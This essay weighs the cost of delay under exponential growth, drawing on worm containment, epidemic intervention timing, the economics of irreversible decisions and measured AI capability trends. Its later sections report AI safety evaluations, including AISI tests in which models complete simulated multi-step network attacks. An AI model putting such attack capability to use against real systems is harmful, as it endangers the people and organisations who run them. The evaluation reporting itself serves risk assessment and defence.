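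They used this strict standard because luck matters early on. After four hours with no defence, the worm had infected 55% of the machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs. In the growth model, that difference equals a head start of about 24 minutes.

The team compared two methods. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to have the worm. Content filtering blocks any message that contains a known piece of the worm, whichever machine sends it. In an ideal network where every machine took part, blacklisting worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes, and content filtering if it was under two hours.

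Blacklisting has to be faster because it starts again with each newly infected machine. At the simulated rate, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If each machine is blocked sooner than that, the reproduction number is below 1 and the outbreak dies out. With content filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filter is ready and then cannot spread at all, so the filter only has to be ready before infections have doubled too many times.

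The time available shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Against a worm that searched ten times as fast, limiting infections to 10% of machines required reacting within three minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with content filtering. At a hundred times the speed, content filtering had to start within two minutes. These times are somewhat too strict for the real Code Red, because its infections doubled about every 26 minutes, compared with about every 14 in the simulation. Under the worked example's assumptions, defenders would have had about 80 seconds to keep Slammer infections to 1%.

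A fast reaction cannot make up for gaps in coverage. With a reaction time of two hours, filters at three quarters of customer networks let the original worm infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines, while filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%. But even with filters at the 100 largest providers, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, a worm ten times as fast infected at least 18% of machines however quickly the filters started, because it kept spreading through the remaining 0.3% of routes.

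### Automatic filtering and false alarms

Human analysts needed hours or days to isolate a new worm, find a distinctive piece of its code and check that harmless traffic did not contain the same piece. An automatic system can do this in seconds, but it starts blocking traffic before anyone checks its results.

*Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes Earlybird, a system that looks for content that recurs in messages from many senders to many recipients, which is common for worms and rare for most other traffic. The researchers ran it on part of a university network in San Diego. At its usual threshold of 30 senders and 30 recipients, Earlybird took up to five seconds to detect the Slammer worm. With a threshold of two of each, it took less than one second but reported about a hundred times as many suspicious strings, most of them probably harmless.

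At Slammer's speed, four extra seconds allow about 39% more infections, which seems acceptable for avoiding 99% of the reports. But these times come from traffic in which Slammer was already common. The stricter setting would take longer at the start of a new outbreak, because 30 infected machines would first have to send traffic across the monitored network.

The strict setting still produced false alarms. Earlybird flagged more than 2,000 combinations of standard text that email and web programs attach to their messages. It also flagged spam and popular files on BitTorrent, where many users exchange pieces of the same file. Singh and his colleagues warned that automatically blocking even part of normal web traffic could be disastrous. They prevented most of these false alarms by listing exceptions in advance. Over eight months the system produced relatively few others, and it detected every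 outbreak reported on the public security mailing lists.

Slammer was unusually easy to filter because its traffic was easy to recognise and used a network port that carried little else of importance. Moore, Paxson and colleagues pointed out that if it had used the port for web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. An automatic defence would have had to block or allow the traffic within seconds, so its operators would have needed to decide beforehand which services they were willing to interrupt.

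Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2008) argued in *Vigilante* that operators would not widely adopt automatic containment unless false alarms were extremely rare. In their design, a machine that detects an attack sends a description of it to the other machines. Each recipient reproduces the attack in an isolated part of its own system and blocks similar messages only if the attack succeeds there, so a mistaken or malicious alert does not cause it to block anything. The team tested a prototype against Slammer, Code Red and a later worm, Blaster. In simulations, the system could contain fast worms even when only a small fraction of the vulnerable machines could detect the attack.

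### Protection switched on in advance

People had time to act before each of these outbreaks. Microsoft had released a fix for Code Red's flaw 23 days before the main outbreak, and one for Slammer's about six months before. Putting off the repair did no damage until the worm appeared, and by then it was too late to prevent the outbreak.

Most owners were slow to fix their machines even after a recent outbreak. Experts expected Code Red to return on 1 August 2001, and the news media covered the warning widely. Moore, Shannon and Brown checked a random sample of previously infected machines every day, and found that the share with the fix rose by only about 1.5% a day in the last week of July. The worm then infected about 275,000 machines on its return, fewer than in July, probably because some owners had installed the fix. The share with the fix rose from 32% to 64% only after that second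 outbreak began.

Software companies could avoid this delay by making protection the default. Windows XP already had a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted incoming traffic. According to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*, it would have protected users against Blaster and two other major worms, Nimda and Sasser, but Microsoft had shipped it turned off and many people never noticed it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported that Microsoft decided to turn the firewall on by default after Blaster spread in August 2003 through a flaw the company had fixed in mid-July.

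A major update the following year switched on a new firewall in almost all configurations and improved automatic updating. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government notice, strongly recommended turning on automatic updates but warned that the new protections might stop some programs from working properly. The old firewall had already blocked harmless tasks such as sharing a printer. A default can reach a very large number of machines. *Planet Scale Software Updates*, by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues, studied a year of requests to Microsoft's update service from more than 300 million computers.

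The same reach makes a faulty update dangerous. On 18 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released one that disrupted computer systems around the world, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). GeekWire reported that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines and that repairing one involved restarting it in a restricted mode and deleting a file. The cause was a defect in the security update, not a false alarm. The update affected about 24 times as many machines as Code Red infected in its first outbreak and more than 100 times as many as Slammer is known to have infected.

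Sending each update to a small group of machines first would limit the damage from such errors, but would leave the other machines unprotected for longer. If no worm is using the flaw yet, a day of testing usually adds little risk. If a worm is already spreading as fast as Slammer did, even a few minutes of testing would delay the update too long to prevent most infections.

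## When waiting a week costs little and when acting early costs more

The delay factor, 2^(d/T), is based on three assumptions: the threat is real, a measure stays in place for as long as the threat lasts, and people who start late respond no more strictly than they would have earlier. If any of these is wrong, a week's delay can do far less harm than the factor implies, and acting at the first sign of danger can even be a mistake.

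### Measures that can last only a month

Suppose a government can keep up strict measures for at most 28 days. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) works out how to use those days to minimize the peak, the largest share of the population infected at one time. It uses a standard epidemic model in which people who recover stay immune. In the model, the reproduction number is 3 and the average infectious period is 14 days, so infections at first double every 4.9 days.

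Without any measures, the peak is about 30%. A well-timed 28-day measure cuts it to just under 15%. If the measure starts a week late, the peak is almost as high as with no measures. Starting a week early also loses much of the benefit, but less than starting a week late.

Starting too early fails because an epidemic can regrow as long as most people are still susceptible. In the extreme case, the government stops all transmission for 28 days when hardly anyone has caught the disease. The number of infectious people falls to 14% of its starting level, then takes another 14 days to return to that level. Nearly everyone is still susceptible, so the epidemic reaches the same peak six weeks later than it would have otherwise.

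The best plan therefore lets the epidemic grow to a certain level, holds it there while more people become immune, and then stops transmission completely for the remaining days. When the measure ends, infections rise to a second peak exactly as high as the first. Morris and colleagues proved that the best-timed versions of simpler plans also have two equal peaks; if no second peak follows, the measure began too late.

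A late start does more harm than an early one because the best start date falls during a period of almost exponential growth. Just under 15% of people are infectious on that date, and another week of growth takes that share most of the way to 30% before the measure begins. After an early start, the highest peak is still to come, but it is lower than it would have been without the measure, and hospitals have time to prepare for it.

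A mild measure that lasts throughout the epidemic makes the timing of strict measures less critical. Cutting the reproduction number by a quarter lengthens the early doubling time from 4.9 to 7.8 days. In the model, this cut adds little to a perfectly timed month of strict measures but greatly reduces the harm from a late one. Morris and colleagues assumed perfect information, which no government has, and advise acting early rather than aiming for the ideal date. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control* likewise found that the best settings were often highly sensitive to the model's parameters.

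The best time to act also depends on the goal. In *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) studied measures that a government can't sustain or repeat. To delay infections as long as possible, the government should act at once. To lower the peak, it should wait until many people are immune. To minimise the total number of infections, it should wait until shortly before the peak.

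At a reproduction number of 2.5, an epidemic stops growing once 60% of people have had the disease, but infections continue as it declines, and the final total is about 89%. A short measure near the peak can prevent many of these later infections. Di Lauro and colleagues give two examples from influenza. In 1918, some American cities that acted later had fewer deaths. In 2009, many schools closed after the first infection, and when they reopened, nearly as many people were susceptible as before.

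This argument for waiting applies only if the epidemic will spread through the population anyway. At the fatality rate of 0.5% to 1% that Di Lauro and colleagues give for COVID-19, infecting 60% of the population would kill 3,000 to 6,000 of every million people. To tell whether a measure is really temporary, they suggest asking whether the government would keep it in place if infections stayed just as high and would rise without it. If so, the measure is sustainable and there is no reason to delay it. They note that a measure people would tolerate only briefly against the mild influenza of 2009 might be sustainable against COVID-19.

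Postponing infections is also useful in itself if medicine is improving. *Counting the costs of COVID-19* (2020) rejected the claim that a temporary lockdown only delays the inevitable, on the grounds that treatments had already advanced and would probably advance further. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier English lockdown could have led to a larger autumn wave, but patients infected in autumn instead of spring would have had a better chance of effective treatment.

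### A later response that adapts

A week's delay can also do little harm if the later response adjusts to it. In *Optimizing Infectious Disease Mitigation Under Dynamic Conditions*, Müller, Sartori and colleagues (2025) assigned costs to both infections and restrictions, then computed how strict the restrictions should be each day to minimise the total. In their main scenario, one person in 10,000 is infectious at the start and infections double about every seven days. The population does nothing for a set time, then responds in the way that minimises the total cost.

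With no delay, 5.16% of the population catches the disease over 455 days. A seven-day delay raises this to 5.55%, an increase of 7.6%, and raises the total cost by 1.2%. The delay factor for a week at this doubling time is 2, which would mean twice as many infections.

The number of infectious people doubles during the week, but from a very low level. Infections in the model last ten days on average, so a total of 5.16% infected over 455 days means that about 0.11% of people are infectious at any one time. That is eleven times the share at the start, so the best policy lets infections rise well above their starting level even if it begins at once. The lost week adds about one infectious person per 10,000. If that excess lasted for the remaining 448 days, it would be enough to explain all the extra infections.

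The COVID-19 simulations for March 2020 covered only a few months, whereas Müller and colleagues cover well over a year, most of which looks nearly the same with or without the delay. In the English simulations, the response also drove infections down from whatever peak they had reached, so a higher peak raised the whole total. Müller and colleagues assume perfect knowledge and an ideal response from the eighth day, but a real government that starts late may go on responding too weakly.

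The total cost rises so little because almost all of it comes from restrictions. Under the study's formulas, keeping 0.1% of people infectious costs one unit a day in restrictions and only about 0.015 in illness, so even a large increase in illness would hardly change the total. Most of the 1.2% rise probably comes from the stricter measures needed to catch up.

These costs depend on how heavily one weighs illness against restrictions, a choice that Müller and colleagues describe as partly a value judgement. If illness counts for a tenth as much, doing nothing has the lowest cost, so delay adds none. If it counts for five times as much, the cost of delay rises substantially. Even the 7.6% increase would mean about 300,000 more infections in a country the size of Germany, or 1,500 to 3,000 deaths at the fatality rates above.

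Delay costs much more if the later response has to bring infections back to where they started. *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes* (Hondou, 2020) proved that letting infections grow and then bringing them back down always costs more than holding them steady from the beginning, if growth is exponential and each further cut in transmission costs more than the last. With the cost formula and growth rate used by Müller and colleagues, holding infections steady for 30 days costs 30 units. Doing nothing for ten days and then cutting the reproduction number to 0.5 for twenty days brings infections back to the same level, but costs 60 units.

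### Waiting to find out whether the threat is real

A government often has to decide whether to act before it knows if a serious threat exists. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and C the cost of acting. If the threat is real, acting now still leaves some damage, D. Waiting for a time w settles the question, but by then a real threat has grown by the delay factor.

| Decision | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is a false alarm |
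|---|---|---|
| Act now | C + D | C |
| Wait for the answer | C + D × 2^(w/T) | 0 |

On average, acting now costs C + pD and waiting costs pC + pD × 2^(w/T). Acting now is therefore better when

pD(2^(w/T) − 1) > (1 − p)C.

The left side is the expected extra damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of acting on a false alarm. If p is 10% and C equals D, acting now is better only if the delay factor is above 10, which takes 3.3 doublings. If the answer will come sooner than that, it pays to wait. The longest wait worth taking is

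T × log₂(1 + (1 − p)C / (pD)).

The next table gives this limit when C equals D.

| Doubling time | Threat 50% likely | Threat 10% likely | Threat 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 3 days | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 23 days | 47 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 66 days | 133 days |

Halving the doubling time halves the longest worthwhile wait, but that wait grows only slowly as the threat becomes less likely. When a threat doubles every three days, lowering its probability from 10% to 1% justifies waiting just ten more days. The ratio of C to D has a similarly weak effect. Early in an outbreak, D may be tiny compared with C, the cost of a lockdown. Even if C is a thousand times D and p is 10%, the longest worthwhile wait is 13 doublings, or 39 days at three days per doubling.

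If the answer takes exactly a week and C equals D, a government facing a threat that doubles every three days should act now if the threat is more than 20% likely. If the threat doubles every 20 days, it would have to be more than 78% likely. So two governments with the same evidence and priorities can both be right to decide differently if one faces a faster-growing threat.

Some answers also come sooner when growth is fast. Estimating a growth rate requires a certain number of cases, and a fast outbreak produces them in fewer days. But the lag between infection and diagnosis doesn't shrink. In Britain in March 2020, that lag was at least nine days. If cases double every three days, nine days is three doublings, which is nearly the whole wait that the 10% example allows.

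### The economics of irreversible decisions

Economists developed this reasoning for decisions that nobody can reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, treated environmental damage as uncertain and permanent. Preserving a wilderness has an extra value because people may learn more about what it is worth while they can still choose whether to build on it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in the 1990s. A company that cannot recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait for more information, even if the factory looks profitable today. Traeger (2013), in *What’s the Option?*, distinguishes the two measures of the value of waiting that grew out of this work.

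In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) explains that irreversibility can be a reason to wait or to act early. A government that can't recover a policy's costs has a reason to wait, because it will regret acting if the problem turns out to be mild. Permanent damage is a reason to act early, since the government will regret the delay if the problem turns out to be severe. In the rule above, C stands for the unrecoverable cost and the growth in D for the permanent damage.

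The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve what is unknown. If waiting would teach a government nothing useful and it would act in a month anyway, it should act today.

*Control fast or control smart* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2018) applied the idea to outbreaks among farm animals. In its simulations, a disease starts on one of 1,000 farms and doubles about every 14 days. Vaccinating a farm costs 80% as much as losing it to the disease. Waiting can avoid unnecessary vaccination, because at the reproduction number used, 1.5, about two in three such outbreaks should die out without intervention. It also lets officials see how fast the remaining outbreaks spread, so they can judge how many farms to vaccinate.

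The average cost was lowest when vaccination began on day 40. For outbreaks that would have lasted more than 50 days, the best date was day 28. These waits are two to three doubling times long. Thompson and colleagues also designed an algorithm that compares, every week, the expected cost of acting now with that of acting on each later date. On average, it did better than fixed rules, such as vaccinating once eight farms have had the disease.

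A low average can hide rare disasters. When a costly outbreak did occur, it tended to be worse under the algorithm than under the fixed rules. *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs*, a 2025 simulation study of strategies that add and remove controls during an outbreak, found differences between strategies only in the largest 2.5% of outbreaks that spread beyond one site. A government that worries more about the worst case than the average one should therefore wait less than the rule suggests.

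For human diseases, Thompson and colleagues cite the 2009 influenza pandemic, when governments paid for widespread measures against a virus that proved far milder than experts had forecast. Other researchers have used the economics of waiting to decide when to buy antiviral drugs for a pandemic. But Di Lauro and colleagues argue that an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn before deciding, and that waiting for information becomes an option only once strong measures are suppressing transmission.

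### Thresholds and uncertain growth

The rule assumes that damage rises smoothly with the size of the threat. If waiting might carry the threat past a point of no return, the left side needs another term, p × q × L, where q is the chance of crossing the threshold during the wait and L is the loss from crossing it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten doublings, one doubling carries a 10% risk. With p at 10% and C equal to D, waiting for even one doubling is then a mistake if L is more than 80 times D. Pindyck agrees that unknown thresholds favour earlier and stronger action, but asks how much earlier and stronger. The answer depends on q and L, which are often the numbers people know least about.

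Uncertainty about the growth rate also makes waiting more harmful than it looks. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3 days or 20. Over two weeks, the first multiplies damage by 25 and the second by 1.6. The average is 13.5, and most of it comes from the fast case because growth compounds. Using the average doubling time of 11.5 days gives a factor of only 2.3, and using the average growth rate gives 6.4.

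Pindyck makes the same mathematical point about discount rates, which economists use to compare future money with money today. A $100 benefit received a century from now is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2% and $2 at 4%. The average of those two values is $8, but discounting at the average rate of 3% gives $5.

But waiting can also resolve uncertainty about how fast a threat is growing. This was the reason for waiting until day 28 in the simulated farm outbreaks that lasted. A government can wait for a better estimate if it would still have time to act afterwards, even at the fastest plausible growth rate.

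### Measures that can be lifted

Under the rule, a false alarm costs all of C, which is too much if the government can stop the measure as soon as the alarm proves false. Suppose it takes a week to find out whether the threat is real, and a real threat would require ten weeks of the measure at a steady cost. A false alarm then costs only a tenth of C. If p is 10% and C equals D, acting now is better if the threat doubles in less than 7.6 days. If a false alarm cost all of C, the threat would have to double in less than 2.1 days.

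Acting early can even reduce the expected time under restrictions. If the threat is real, waiting w days adds w × r/s days of restrictions later, where r is the rate of growth and s the rate of decline. If it is a false alarm, acting now adds w unnecessary days. Acting now therefore means fewer days of restrictions on average when p × r/s is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability that the threat is real, however long the wait. In England's first wave r/s was about 4.7, so p would only have to exceed about 18%, even before counting the infections avoided.

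Some losses remain after a measure is lifted. A business that failed during a week of closure may not reopen, and people who complied with one false alarm may be slower to comply with the next warning. Other measures can't be reversed at all. In the farm vaccination simulations, for example, nobody could recover the cost of a dose already given, which is partly why waiting worked so well.

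## AI capability doubling every few months

In an epidemic, harm grows almost in proportion to infections because a fairly constant share of infected people die. For AI, researchers have most carefully tracked a measure of ability, the length of task that a model can complete, which has been doubling every few months. At that pace, the delay factor is barely above 1 for a week and about ten for a year. It is harder to determine whether harm grows by the same factors.

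### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The method, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

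1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how sharply success drops with length. When t equals h the chance is 50%, whatever b is, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon still can't do everything a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they are comparable to a freelancer or a new employee, who would need longer than someone who already knew the project.

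METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or faster-than-exponential growth. It has seen no slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve like the one for computer worms.

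### From seven months to 3.6

METR initially estimated, in March 2025, that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

In January 2026 METR revised its estimates of AI time horizons, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the old and the new tasks, though METR had kept the old measurements for the earliest models. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161, compared with every 165 days on the old tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the new tasks and 109 on the old.

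Much of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capability at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached up to 27 hours of human work on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, calls this about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

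A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is between METR's two January figures for recent years, so it confirms the faster pace but doesn't show a further acceleration. The endpoints, about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, give a slightly slower rate of 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR changed the tasks in between, so the two calculations need not agree exactly.

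Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls forecasting in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided her forecast had been much too low. But the 95% range for the new model was 5.3 to 66 hours, which allows for anything from no growth since the previous model to more than three and a half doublings. The 27 hours measured in November, on harder tasks, is close to her original forecast.

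### How firm the doubling time is

METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. If the estimates are all too high by the same factor, every model's horizon is too high by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

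*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are wrong by as much as people differ from one another. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large equals more than four months of progress. One bias could not be checked with the data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time is different.

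A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed may have come from crossing this easy range. That can't explain the growth since the spring of 2025, all of which was at horizons above 30 minutes.

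### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Models do worse where success depends on judgment. For the November report, METR asked them to design new AI tests for its own researchers, and the staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving here too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to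 calculate a doubling time for judgment.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from the research institute Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), author and investor Ramez Naam used data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate how far AI's performance on ordinary work lags behind METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, he found time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. If ordinary work followed the same curve with a delay, those gaps would put it about a year and a half behind. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation,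 so the lag seems to be widening. Naam compares real work with projections rather than measurements on METR's tasks, so some of the gap could come from the projections.

### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It uses a stricter standard of 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. In November 2025, it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

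Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

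The Decoder reports a second estimate, from the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The cyber estimates show somewhat slower growth than METR's, though the gap may disappear once the models that broke AISI's trend are included.

### What a delay costs at these rates

The table applies the delay factor to each estimate.

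| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a week | Growth in a month | Multiple after a year | Multiple after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, since 2019 | 196 days | 2.5% | 11% | 3.6 | 7 |
| Software, since 2023 (January 2026 estimate) | 131 days | 3.8% | 17% | 6.9 | 18 |
| Software, since 2024 (January 2026 estimate) | 89 days | 5.6% | 27% | 17 | 71 |
| Software (November 2026 estimate) | 3.6 months | 4.5% | 21% | 10 | 32 |
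| Cyber (November 2025 estimate) | 8 months | 2.0% | 9% | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Cyber (February 2026 estimate) | 4.7 months | 3.4% | 16% | 5.9 | 14 |

The choice among these estimates hardly matters for a decision about a one-week delay, but the software estimates differ by a factor of ten for a law that takes 18 months to pass and take effect. All of the estimates assume steady growth. If AI sped up its own development, the doubling time would shorten during the wait.

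When COVID-19 cases doubled every three days, they went through 2.3 doublings in a week. If AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, it takes a little over eight months to grow by the same factor. With Ferguson's slower doubling times for Britain, a week of the epidemic is equivalent to between six and seven months of AI progress. A month of Ebola at a 20-day doubling time is equivalent to about five and a half months, and a minute of the Slammer worm to about two years.

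Delaying an AI policy by a week therefore does very little harm by this measure, but governments rarely delay technology policy by only a week. AI capability doubles five times during 18 months of consultation and legislation, as many times as an epidemic that doubles every three days does in 15 days.

Capability also rises in jumps, when companies release new models, rather than along a smooth curve. If releases come every two and a half months, the trend implies an increase of about 62% each time. A week's delay then makes no difference in about ten weeks out of eleven, but in the week of a release it means facing the full 62% increase. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, during which the trend rises by 5% to 9%. A developer that holds a model back for a test of that length gives up little capability on average, while a test completed after the release may come too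 late to affect it.

### Whether harm grows as fast as ability

A model that can do 27 hours of work causes harm only when someone misuses it or it does something its users did not intend, so harm may grow at a different rate from the time horizon. Suppose that harm per day is proportional to h^a, where h is the time horizon and a is an unknown constant. If a is 1, harm doubles as fast as the time horizon. If a is one half, harm doubles every 7.2 months and grows about threefold in a year. If a is 2, it doubles every 1.8 months and grows a hundredfold in a year. Nobody has measured a, and it could differ between kinds of harm or change over time.

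Harm may also increase suddenly, because an attack on a computer network achieves little if it fails at the last step. AISI built a simulated attack, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps. If each step succeeded independently 90% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A model can improve for years with hardly any effect on such a task, then go most of the way from failure to success in a short period.

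In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The test networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. The results show that the models can carry out long attacks, but they don't show how often the models would succeed against a company with a security team.

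Defences may improve at the same time, often with the same models, so the effect of a delay depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If attackers' ability doubled every 3.6 months and defenders' every 4.7, the ratio between them would double only every 15 months. If both grew equally fast, a delay might not change the balance. AISI notes that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until its owner installs the fix. After Code Red, owners of infected machines took weeks to do so, even though the news media were warning them.

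Delay can do more lasting damage with AI than in an epidemic because action may stop capability from growing without reducing it. A lockdown makes infections fall, so even a higher peak eventually subsides, but a halt to AI development would leave existing models as capable as they already were. In the earlier formula for total harm, the rate of decline, s, would be zero, and harm would continue until better defences reduced it. If harm is proportional to capability, halting a month later means 21% more harm every day from then on.

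A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published for anyone to download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For earlier open models, the gap had been six to ten months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best open model has between a third and a little over half of the leading closed model's horizon.

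When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, this gap gives governments and companies perhaps four to seven months to prevent someone from publishing a model with the same ability. That is enough time for a decision that takes a month, but not for one that takes a year.

### Reports of AI-assisted attacks

Counts of actual attacks would be a more direct test. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A marked rise over three months could reflect exponential growth, steady growth or a single jump.

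Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. If growth was steady, the doubling time was about nine months or less. But the count covers recorded flaws rather than attacks, and many of these discoveries help defenders.

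The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled. That number is a closer measure of harm than the total number of flaws, and it grew much more slowly than time horizons, which grow tenfold a year. Using it to measure harm would put the constant a, which links harm to ability, at roughly 0.4 or somewhat more. However, the count includes each exploited flaw only once, whether attackers used it against one organisation or 10,000.

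Japanese figures suggest faster growth. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen about eightfold. If it grew steadily over five or six months, it doubled about every two months, faster than any estimate for capability. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count includes others.

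None of these sources shows exponential growth, because a comparison of before and after can't distinguish it from a one-time jump. The British agency's date of September suggests a jump, as would the Japanese figures if most of the increase came in the autumn. A jump could have occurred because models had become capable and cheap enough for ordinary criminals to use. Monthly counts of confirmed AI-assisted intrusions, gathered in the same way for a year or more, would help show whether the growth was exponential or a single jump.

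### The early pandemic or a slow transformation

Some commentators compare AI today with COVID-19 in February 2020. Outside China, few cases were known, daily life looked normal, and people who projected the growth forward sounded alarmist. These commentators argue that people make the same mistake when they judge AI by what it can do now rather than by how fast it is improving. For example, a forecast by Cotra, who studies the trend for a living, looked too cautious within weeks.

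The comparison between AI and COVID-19 is right about compounding and about the danger of waiting until the harm is obvious. It is weaker on what the curve measures, because epidemiologists in February 2020 could estimate deaths by multiplying infections by a fatality rate, however uncertain, while nobody has a comparable figure for converting a doubling of AI's time horizon into harm. Extrapolation can also fail when the curve measures the right quantity, as it did in the CDC's Ebola projection for Liberia. AI progress is also slower than the spread of the virus. If AI is where COVID-19 was in mid-February 2020, the five weeks that remained before England's lockdown correspond to about three and a half years of AI progress at the present rate.

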